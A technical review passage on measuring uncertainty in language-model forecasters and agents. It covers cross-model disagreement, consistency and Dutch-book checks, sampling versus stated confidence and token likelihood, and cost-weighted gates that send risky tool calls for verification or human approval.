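Forecasts from different models can vary much more than forecasts from repeated runs of one model. Cao and colleagues gave the Apple question to three other research agents, which forecast 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43. With AuditForecast's 0.19, the four forecasts average 0.455 and their standard deviation is about 0.20, roughly five times the usual spread between AuditForecast's runs. Their average Brier score is 0.2465, which is the sum of the mean forecast's Brier score (0.2070) and the variance of the forecasts (0.0395).

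Cao and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how much such agents usually differ. The agents disagreed partly because the one that forecast 0.75 relied on a closing price just below $299 from six days earlier, while the others had found that the shares closed at $297.84 the day before or had fallen further overnight. An agent could discover this missing state by comparing the facts behind the forecasts.

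Researchers first valued this variety because it improved accuracy. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined forecasts from 12 language models. Li and colleagues report that the combined forecasts rivalled a human crowd's on 31 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. By the variance identity, the mean of 12 forecasts always scores better than the 12 do on average, unless they are all identical. This is true whether or not the models disagree more on the questions that their average gets wrong.

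The benefit shrinks if the models make similar forecasts. Li and colleagues gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no web search or other context. The models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.42 on questions that resolved before 2025. The average rose to 0.62 on questions that resolved from the end of June 2025, which Li and colleagues treat as later than the training data. They attribute the rise mainly to the Claude models, which converged on the same cautious forecasts.

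Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If every model reasonably gives an event a probability of 0.1 and it happens, they all have a squared error of 0.81, so the correlation doesn't prove that the models share false beliefs. But it does mean that when one model misses by a lot, the others often do too, and their forecasts may then be close together.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) tested whether disagreement across models is related to errors that people, rather than the models, later made. Models from seven providers read the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers take questions from analysts, and scored each transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. The models' rankings of the transcripts had an average correlation of only 0.52.

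Boustanifar and Mansouri put the models' scores on a common scale, calculated their spread on each measure for each call, and averaged the spread over the measures. They found no significant relation between this average and the errors in analysts' subsequent forecasts, controlling for characteristics such as the company's size and its earnings surprise. The average was also not significantly related to disagreement among the analysts, trading volume or the variance of share returns.

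This result counts against treating model disagreement as a general sign that a situation is hard to predict. It is weaker evidence about event forecasts, because the models were describing a text, not forecasting. A nonsignificant result also doesn't rule out a weak relation.

Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the future. In one call transcript, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 because of that discussion, while Qwen cited the same discussion and gave a score of 0. The models disagreed about what counts as political risk. Loosely worded questions about events can cause the same problem. For example, one model may count a long delay as a disrupted flight while another counts only a cancellation.

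Some models also give consistently higher scores than others. On average, about a third of the variance in the raw scores came from such differences between providers, and another third came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. If one forecaster is always 10 points above another, the gap adds the same spread to every question, so it doesn't help identify which forecast will miss. An agent that compares several models should first correct for each model's usual level, as Boustanifar and Mansouri did.

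### Contradictions between related forecasts

An agent can also look for disagreement by asking related questions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 that the flight will be cancelled and, in a separate session, 0.8 that it won't be. These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so at least one is off by 0.05 or more, whatever happens to the flight. Repeating either question might not reveal this error, because the model could give the same forecast in all ten samples.

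Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind and measured how far forecasts broke each rule. One measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory probabilities. They then tested whether forecasters that broke the rules more also had worse Brier scores. They used questions from forecasting sites and questions a language model generated from news articles.

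| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of P times the chance of Q given P equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chance of both P and Q fits the separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance of P or Q fits the separate chances | 0.14 | −0.24 |
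| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first rule is easy to apply to the flight. Suppose a model gives a strike a probability of 0.4 and a cancellation a probability of 0.5 if there is a strike. The probability of both should then be 0.2. If the model gives 0.35 when asked for that probability directly, its forecasts are inconsistent.

These correlations compare forecasters with one another. They suggest that a developer could use consistency to choose an agent's model before any events have resolved, but they don't show which of that model's forecasts will miss. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. The models were from 2024 or earlier. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, broke the rule about P and "not P" by at least as much as the flight example in more than half the cases, so the check would have flagged most of its questions.

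Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for contradictions across a whole set of forecasts at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. They gave models 60 days of a share's returns and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in possible outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be the model's probability for the event, and let $b_i$ be the trader's stake. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is

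$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \sum_i b_i (M_{ij}-p_i).$$

In one example, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns and 0.8167 to the combined range, even though the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader using these probabilities as prices could buy a third of a unit of each narrow range, sell a third of a unit of the combined range, and make about 0.011 whatever the return turned out to be.

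Andrews and Sarkar prove that the same number, $\ell(p)$, also measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent. At least one forecast must change by $\ell(p)$ or more to make them consistent, and none has to change by more than $\ell(p)$. True probabilities are always consistent, so at least one forecast must be wrong by $\ell(p)$ or more, which is 1.1 percentage points in the example. But a small $\ell(p)$ does not show that the forecasts are accurate, because a forecaster that is certain every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly consistent and will almost always be wrong.

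Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have covered the test period, which could have affected their accuracy scores. As in Paleka and colleagues' study, the correlation is across models, not across questions.

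The difference between these tests and resampling is clearest for GPT-OSS-120B. At a temperature of 1, 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five passes, but its forecasts still contradicted one another. Averaging the five passes reduced the contradictions only modestly. However, the average contradiction was only 0.2 percentage points, so the contradictions prove only a very small amount of error in this model's forecasts.

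Adding irrelevant remarks to the prompt increased the contradictions, most of all when the remark said that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. An agent could also test a forecast by adding such a remark and checking whether the forecast changes. Unlike resampling, this test changes the input, so it can reveal a forecast that is stable only under one wording.

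Removing contradictions between forecasts is easier than making the forecasts more accurate. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared, so an agent using the test has to ask the questions separately. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. This worked for the consistency rules they enforced, but did not reliably improve accuracy. If the model's forecasts about the flight contradict each other, the agent therefore has more reason to look for news of the strike than to average the forecasts.

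## Is sampling better than stated confidence or token likelihood?

Drawing ten predictions of what `mv` will do takes up to ten times as much computation as drawing one. An agent can get a confidence score from a single prediction by asking the model for a probability, reading the likelihood of the tokens the model wrote, or asking the model to judge its own prediction. If one of these scores identifies wrong predictions as well as disagreement among the ten samples does, the nine extra samples add little.

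None of the studies discussed here compares all of these scores on outcome predictions. The matched tests in this section used answers to questions, calls to software tools and complete agent runs, so their figures apply to outcome predictions only by analogy.

### How an agent gets each score

Stated confidence is the easiest to obtain. You prompt the model to write a probability after its prediction, which adds a few tokens and works with any model that returns text. But the probability is generated text too, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. A world model could write "95%" after predicting a move into `archive`, even if it would predict something else in half of its other samples.

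How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared six ways of asking and found AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.74 on mathematics questions. Three of the six used a second call in which the model read the full reasoning before giving a confidence, but this did not reliably help.

Token likelihood needs no extra call, but the software must report token probabilities. It measures the probability the model assigned to this particular text, including its wording. Three common ways to combine the token probabilities into one score are to multiply them, average their logarithms, or take the lowest. Suppose two predictions have 40 tokens each. In the first, one token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest have a probability of 1. In the second, every token has a probability of 0.98. The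 products are similar, at 0.50 and 0.45, and averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean of about 0.98 for both. Only the lowest probability, 0.5 against 0.98, distinguishes a prediction with one uncertain token from one with slight uncertainty at every token.

For self-judged truth, often written P(True), the model is given the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". This takes one short extra call and also needs token probabilities. The second call may expose a mistake the model made while writing, such as misreading a directory listing, but it cannot supply a listing that is missing from both prompts.

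Sampling needs only the model's text output if the agent counts votes, but the model has to generate the whole prediction again for each sample. If a prediction takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, ten samples take 10,000. Del and colleagues let their models write up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

An agent's access to the model often determines which measure it can use. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that many companies now offer their models only through restricted interfaces. They class semantic entropy as a method that needs the model's internal scores, but this is true only of the likelihood-weighted version. An agent using a hosted model without token probabilities can therefore still use stated confidence, the agreement share and count-based semantic entropy.

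### When a likely answer would change

A high token likelihood can hide an uncertain outcome if the model reasons before it answers. For the `mv` prompt, the model might first write "`archive` is probably a directory", giving the word "directory" a probability of 0.5. The tokens of the answer `archive/report.txt` might then have a combined probability of 0.95, because the answer follows from that assumption. In another sample, the model could write "`archive` probably doesn't exist" and give an equally high probability to the answer that the file gets a new name.

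Scoring the whole text would include the uncertain word, but also every harmless choice of phrasing. If the reasoning contains 60 other tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, they multiply the likelihood by about 0.30, which lowers it more than the one word that decided the outcome does.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives an example of a model that appeared certain but changed its answer when resampled. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, and the entropy over its possible next tokens was 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C.

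The example is hard to explain. If the model had given "D" a probability above 0.999 in the same position each time, five samples would all have been "D" more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Something must have differed between the two measurements, such as the text before the answer letter, but Mudgal doesn't identify it. The study also used only 20 to 50 questions for each pair of models and dataset, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Another small model in the study, Gemma3-1B, had the opposite problem and repeated its wrong answers across samples.

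Sampling has no such advantage when the model gives a short answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. Reading an exit code's probability directly is then more precise than estimating it from ten samples, as with the error types in Ko and colleagues' model. Ten samples will all agree about 74 per cent of the time if the probability is 0.97 and 99 per cent of the time if it is 0.999. Both sets will usually be unanimous, although each sample is thirty times as likely to give a different answer when the probability is 0.97.

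### Why likelihood did better on tool calls

Ye and colleagues compared the scores on calls to software tools, which also have a fixed format. They gave 1,000 requests to eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They left out the few responses that were not valid calls and checked whether each greedy response called the right functions with the right arguments. For the sampling scores, they drew ten more responses at a temperature of 1.

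The likelihood of the whole call had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for self-judged truth. Comparing the calls' parsed structure instead of their exact text raised semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.74. The typical standard error for a single model was about 0.03, so the order could be different for any one model.

One of the wrong function calls shows why sampling added so little. A 7-billion-parameter model looking up the value of a sculpture added `year=1882`, an argument the function did not accept. The samples differed only in punctuation, so semantic entropy did not flag the error. Token likelihood did reflect some uncertainty, because the model gave the token `year` a slightly lower probability.

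This pattern held generally. The models gave the tokens in a function call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for the function calls and 6.4 for the answers. Semantic entropy performed as well as token likelihood when Ye and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 or drew 30 samples, but it still did worse on tests that included requests none of the available functions could satisfy.

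The likelihood measure that best ranked right calls above wrong ones was not the best calibrated. The product of the token probabilities was lower than the models' accuracy, the average was higher, and the probability of the least certain token was closest. Leaving out tokens that the format requires, such as an equals sign, reduced the product's calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091 but did not significantly improve its ranking of right and wrong calls.

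These tool calls are actions, not outcome predictions, but a world model that directly fills in a short form, with fields for the exit code and the remaining files, would produce similar text. Token likelihood may therefore work well for it. If the model first writes several sentences about the folder, the evidence from tool calls is much less relevant.

### Reasoning models answering questions

Del and colleagues made the most direct comparison of sampling with stated confidence. They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. The models answered each question ten times and stated a confidence each time. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those ten answers to see how the scores improved with more samples.

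With several samples, stated confidence is averaged over those that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROCs averaged over models and question sets.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
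| Agreement share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A single stated confidence did better than agreement between two samples in every group of subjects. This is partly because two samples either match or differ, so their agreement share can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many right and wrong answers tied. A stated confidence can take about a hundred values.

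With eight samples, the agreement share's AUROC was only 1 to 3 points below that of stated confidence. Going from five samples to eight added 2 to 3 points to the AUROC of agreement and less than 2 to that of stated confidence. Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not outperform stated confidence in the range they tested. This is true of the averages, but with eight samples agreement was ahead on 4 of the 17 question sets. These included law questions, where it reached 0.668 against 0.594, and the AIME mathematics problems, where it reached 0.900 against 0.817, though the AIME gap is imprecise because there were only 60 problems.

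The sampling temperature may also have made agreement a less useful signal of reliability. Two of the three models ran at 0.6, as their developers recommend, and lower temperatures tend to make samples more alike.

Long reasoning also seems to change the comparison. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with short and long reasoning under the same total token budget, and agreement between samples was a much weaker signal with long reasoning. A model that reasons at length may consider and reject several answers within one sample, so some of the doubt that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples could affect its stated confidence. An agent whose world model reasons at length therefore has more reason to ask it for a stated confidence than results from older models suggest.

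### When a second signal adds information

Averaging the agreement share and the stated confidence gave the largest gain. With two samples, the average did better than either score alone did with eight.

A second score helps when it correctly orders answers that the first score ties or puts in the wrong order. In the invented example below, the model answers each question twice.

| Answer | Agreement share | Stated confidence | Average |
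|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.850 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

Agreement gives the first wrong answer the same score as both right answers, and stated confidence ranks the second wrong answer above one of the right ones. Each score has an AUROC of 0.75. The average of the two scores ranks both right answers first and has an AUROC of 1.

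Averaging the two scores can change the ranking of answers only if the scores rank some answers differently. Del and colleagues measured their agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two scores rank every pair in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was lowest in mathematics and with few samples, which is also where averaging helped most, and it rose as they drew more samples. The exact weights made little difference as long as both scores had some influence.

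Two scores from the same model can still be wrong at the same time. A model that always assumes `archive` is a directory may also state high confidence in every sample, so the average is misleading too. The output of `ls -F` shows whether `archive` is a directory, which is information that neither score contains.

Vashurin and colleagues proposed another combined method, CoCoA, in 2025. Ye and colleagues describe it as a score that combines the likelihood of a response with the similarity of the samples, so it needs both token probabilities and several full responses. Ye and colleagues did not test CoCoA on tool calls, and they caution that their finding applies only to sampling scores based on entropy.

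If such a score multiplied a penalty for low likelihood by the average difference between samples, it would be zero whenever all the samples agreed. The call with `year=1882` would therefore score zero no matter how uncertain the model was about `year`. Adding the two parts would keep the likelihood penalty, but they would need to be on comparable scales, or the larger one would determine nearly every ranking.

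### Scoring whole runs of an agent

In the same five-model experiment that compared actions with results, Bouchard and Chauhan found that none of the scores reliably predicted whether an agent would complete its task. The table compares those two averages with those for the other types of score. Each is the highest AUROC among a type's variants, averaged over the combinations of model and dataset.

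| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average of the highest AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-judgment | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on results | Three more runs and three calls to a judge | 0.686 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs and six entailment checks | 0.603 |

Token probabilities did poorly even with at least twelve variants to choose from. A single self-judgment scored within about 1.5 points of the score for agreement on actions, which required three complete extra runs.

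Token probabilities performed poorly largely because many steps had to be combined into one score. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the average likelihood over the run had an AUROC of 0.725, but the likelihood of the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.228. For GPT-4o mini, the score of the least certain step, adjusted for length, had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. Individual figures are imprecise because some of these datasets had few successes or failures, but 91 of the 240 results for token probabilities were below 0.5.

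Self-judgment included P(True) and stated confidence. On BFCL-v4, P(True) did best, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, while agreement on actions or results reached about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models. On the airline tasks, P(True) ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, and some form of agreement had the highest AUROC for four of the five models. A developer who chose a score based on one set of tasks could therefore find that it works poorly on another.

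The self-judging model also read each run up to the agent's final action, so its judgment would come too late to stop an earlier overwrite. An agent that predicts one command at a time doesn't need to combine steps, but these results don't show how well self-judgment would work on a single prediction.

### A baseline that uses only the step number

At each step, Lin and colleagues had the agent state the probability that it would eventually succeed. They compared this stated confidence with a baseline, a small statistical model that received only the number of steps taken so far. The table gives AUROCs for predicting success.

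| Task and model | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The difference on HotpotQA was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, where the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task, stated confidence was clearly worse. Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed.

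The step number predicts the outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early. With Qwen3.5-9B, runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14 per cent of the time. An agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. Yet the model's stated confidence was too low near the start of a run and far too high near the end.

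This baseline could not help an agent choose between commands, because every command it might propose at step 12 has the same step number. A confidence score that only tracks elapsed time would have the same weakness, even if it seemed informative over a whole run.

Lin and colleagues also asked for the agent's confidence in each action on ALFWorld. Llama's stated confidence averaged 0.84 at the first step that moved the agent further from its goal. Their other figures imply that Llama's average over all steps was about the same, so its confidence hardly fell when it first made a mistake.

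A more recent model gave a different result on question answering. When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026, the model's stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number did. The runs were short, averaging 2.7 steps, and the step number had an AUROC of only 0.495. Gemini answered 72 per cent of questions correctly, against 66 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). The test did not include resampling, so it doesn't show whether sampling disagreement would have done better.

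Lin and colleagues rescaled Llama's stated confidence on ALFWorld to fit the observed success rate. Its calibration error fell to almost zero, but the forecast was nearly constant at 11 per cent and was no better than chance at separating successes from failures (AUROC 0.498).

### Choosing a score for outcome predictions

Token likelihood did best on short, structured calls, while stated confidence combined with agreement between samples did best on questions that models answered after long reasoning. For a world model that reasons before predicting the result of `mv`, two samples with a stated confidence for each are a sensible starting point. If the world model fills in a few fixed fields without reasoning, the likelihood of those fields is worth testing first.

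Samples also contain the alternative outcomes, which might include an overwrite, while a stated confidence of 50 per cent gives only a probability. The agent may therefore need more than two samples before running a command that could destroy data, even if the extra ones hardly improve the AUROC.

Every figure in the table below comes from answers, actions or whole runs, and none from outcome predictions.

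| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Best evidence (AUROC) | Measured on | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 0.69–0.74 from one sample | Answers | High confidence in wrong predictions |
| Token likelihood | Token probabilities | None | 0.76, against 0.72 for semantic entropy | Actions | A likely answer can rest on an uncertain assumption |
| Self-judged truth | Token probabilities | One short call | 0.75–0.85 on BFCL-v4 | Whole runs | As low as 0.23 on airline tasks |
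| Agreement share | Text | Seven more samples | 0.71–0.79 from eight samples | Answers | The same error in every sample |
| Agreement and stated confidence | Text | One more sample | 0.75–0.84 from two samples | Answers | The same false assumption can affect both |
| Likelihood and sample similarity, as in CoCoA | Token probabilities | Several more samples | Not tested in these comparisons | – | A product can discard the likelihood when samples agree |
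| Step number | Step count | None | 0.76–0.77 on ALFWorld | Whole runs | The same for every action at a given step |

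## How should a threshold be set, and what does it cost?

A developer has to make the six choices below to turn disagreement into a gate. The first four affect the scores themselves, so a threshold is valid only for the settings used to fit it. The evidence on sampling settings comes from question answering, mathematics and content moderation, and the evidence on responses comes from a simulation. None of it comes from tests on outcome predictions.

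| Choice | A bad setting | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Too low: samples repeat one answer and errors pass | Too high: samples of correct predictions differ at random |
| Number of samples | Too few: the score varies from run to run | Too many: sampling costs more than the gate saves |
| Reasoning | Shared: every sample rests on the same assumption | Fresh each time where none is needed: wasted tokens |
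| Grouping | Too coarse: an overwrite counts as a harmless move | Too fine: a timestamp counts as a different outcome |
| Threshold | Too high: few errors caught | Too low: many needless checks |
| Response | Too weak: new samples that lack the same fact | Too strong: asking the user what `ls` would show |

### Temperature

At a low temperature, a model tends to repeat the same answer even when it is wrong. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models gave more wrong answers that looked certain when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.5. Scores based on sampling can't be expected to work at very low temperatures, according to *Generating with Confidence* (2023).

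A high temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best on TriviaQA at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. But *Inv-Entropy* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and found that semantic entropy's detection score rose from 0.548 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4, the highest temperature tested.

Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found in *Monte Carlo Temperature* that the best temperature depends on both the model and the questions. For Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on a set of arithmetic problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA. They therefore suggest drawing each of five samples at a different temperature, from 0.1 to 1.0. On average, this scored 3.8 per cent below the best fixed temperature, which they could identify only from the test results. A temperature chosen on other models and datasets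 scored 5.3 per cent below the best, and a random fixed temperature scored 5.9 per cent below. Mixing temperatures is so far a reasonable default for a developer without labelled examples, but the gain is small.

A developer with labelled examples can fit the temperature to them. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* compares a fitted temperature with two common fixed ones. The table shows AUROCs for count-based semantic entropy with Qwen2.5-7B.

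| Questions | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

On the first two datasets, most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, and fitting added only one or two points.

### How many samples, and should each reason afresh?

Increasing the number of samples from two to five raised the average AUROC of count-based semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.76 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Ciosek and colleagues tested. Beyond five, the benefit depends on how the agent uses the score. In the *Token-Level Temperature Scaling* experiments, going from 5 to 25 samples for a Llama model on Natural Questions hardly changed the AUROC. Calibration kept improving, but only slightly after about ten samples. An agent that needs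 to find a rare but harmful outcome may need many more samples.

With few samples, chance also affects whether the gate stops an action. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* notes that random sampling makes uncertainty scores vary considerably between runs. Suppose a world model gives its main prediction a probability of 0.9, and the gate stops any action with an entropy above 0.4 nats. With ten samples, one differing sample gives an entropy of 0.33, which passes. The gate stops the action only when at least two samples differ, which happens about 26 per cent of the time. With five samples, one differing sample gives an entropy of 0.50, so the same threshold stops the action 41 per cent of the time. Ending sampling early when the samples agree, as TrACE does, also changes the possible scores, so it needs its own threshold.

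The way disagreement changes during reasoning may depend less on these settings than its final size does. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes a test that samples completions at successive steps of a solution. Solutions were more accurate when the entropy moved steadily in one direction. The difference in accuracy was 14 to 23 percentage points across four temperatures, with no consistent trend as temperature changed, and the result held with 3, 5 or 10 samples per step.

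If a model reasons before it answers, each sample needs its own reasoning. Let $r$ be a line of reasoning, $x$ the prompt and $o$ the predicted outcome. The model's probability for the outcome is

$$P(o \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(o \mid x, r).$$

If an agent keeps one piece of reasoning, such as the assumption that `archive` is a directory, and resamples only the final prediction, it may get ten identical answers even when ten fresh attempts would split 5–3–2. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in models that label content. Averaging over fresh reasoning moved some of their extreme probabilities towards the middle. Performance improved with more runs, with diminishing returns, and was best at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

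### An invented example of a gate's cost

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and its world model mispredicts 50 of them. The gate catches 30 of the 50 and wrongly stops 95 of the other 950. Only 30 of its 125 alarms, or 24 per cent, are correct.

A gate can reduce the total cost of errors and checks even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a check costs 1 and always finds the error if there is one, while a missed error costs 50. Without the gate, the 50 errors cost 2,500. With it, the 20 missed errors cost 1,000 and the 125 checks cost 125, for a total of 1,125, not counting the cost of the samples.

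If a missed error costs $L$, the gate breaks even with having no gate when

$$50L = 20L + 125, \qquad L = \frac{125}{30} \approx 4.2.$$

Sampling raises this figure. If the samples for each action cost a tenth as much as a check, they add 100 to the total, and $L$ must exceed 7.5.

The gate is worth using only if it also costs less than checking every action, which costs 1,000 here. At an error cost of 50, this gate costs more than that.

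| Vote among ten samples | Actions | Mispredicted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 700 | 12 | 1.7% |
| 9–1 | 175 | 8 | 4.6% |
| More divided | 125 | 30 | 24% |

Checking an action is worthwhile if its probability of error times $L$ exceeds the cost of a check. With $L = 50$, the cut-off is 2 per cent, so the gate should also stop the 9–1 votes. The total cost then falls to 900, made up of 600 for the 12 missed errors and 300 for the checks. With $L = 20$, the cut-off is 5 per cent and the original threshold is right. The total cost is then 525, compared with 1,000 for checking either everything or nothing.

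Even at 900, the gate saves only the equivalent of 100 checks compared with checking everything, so it loses its advantage if sampling uses more than a tenth of a check's resources per action. Running `ls -F` usually takes far less computation than generating ten predictions, so an agent that only needs to know what `archive` is should run the command. A gate is more useful when the check is slow or disruptive, such as copying a large database or interrupting a person.

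### Turning disagreement into a probability

The calculation above used error rates, so entropies have to be converted to error rates before they can be used in it. An entropy of 0.33 nats does not mean a 33 per cent chance of error, nor does a 9–1 vote mean a 10 per cent chance. To calibrate the score, a developer collects predictions with known results and measures how often predictions with each score were wrong. Isotonic regression fits a curve to these results that never falls as the score rises. It may give two scores the same probability but never reverses their order, so it can make the score usable as a probability without making it much better at ranking predictions.

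Calibration matters most for unanimous votes. Their raw disagreement is zero, so a gate that used the raw score as the probability of error would calculate an expected loss of zero and let every unanimous prediction through, whatever the stakes. After calibration, each has a 1.7 per cent chance of being wrong. If an error would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1.7 and a check is worthwhile. The score still doesn't separate the 12 wrong unanimous predictions from the 688 right ones, but the agent can check the unanimous predictions with the highest stakes.

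The developer also has to decide which event the probability refers to, because a correct prediction can describe a harmful action. To estimate the chance of harm, the developer needs labels for whether each action caused harm, and the estimate must use both what the samples predict and how much they differ.

### CASEL: weighing probability by consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, apply this reasoning to agents that call software tools. CASEL estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that a proposed call is wrong and the consequence $\hat{c}$ if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask for clarification, ask a person for approval or abstain. When neither unclear intent nor outdated information calls for a special response, it picks the feasible response $m$ with the lowest value of

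$$J(m) = \gamma_m\, \hat{p}\, \hat{c} + \lambda k(m) + \mu q(m).$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that remain after the response, $k$ is the computation the response uses, $q$ is the burden it places on people, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The consequence estimate starts from a fixed severity for each tool and increases with factors such as the number of records affected. A sandbox is available only for reversible changes or tools that offer a trial run.

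The table shows the costs for three example calls that each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. It uses the constants from Zhang and colleagues' simulation, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.015$.

| Call | Consequence | Run | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | **0.05** | – |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | **0.06** |

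A gate that used only uncertainty would treat all three alike.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds. They counted a run as harmful if at least one high-consequence action failed. The three rules below that use checks had the same responses available and used the same amount of computation.

| Rule | Harmful runs | Average harm | Actions sent for approval | Runs without a failed action |
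|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% | 29.5% |
| Highest failure probability first | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Highest probability times consequence first | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.0% |

Most of the improvement over the uncertainty rule therefore doesn't require CASEL's full formula. Multiplying probability by consequence reduced harm slightly more, but sent 45 per cent more actions to a person. The choice of response also mattered greatly. When CASEL could only verify, 15.53 per cent of runs were harmful.

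Calibration had a smaller effect in this simulation, where using the raw failure score raised the share of harmful runs by 1.20 percentage points. Systematic underestimation was much worse. Halving every estimated probability raised the share to 16.6 per cent. Samples that agree too often could cause that kind of underestimate.

Zhang and colleagues ranked these rules using assumed rather than measured values for the effectiveness of each response. For example, they assumed that verification leaves 42 per cent of errors and approval leaves 4 per cent. Halving the effectiveness of every response raised CASEL's share of harmful runs to 21.0 per cent, still below the uncertainty rule's 24.3 per cent. They also simulated the failure score, so the results don't show how well sampling disagreement would work in its place.

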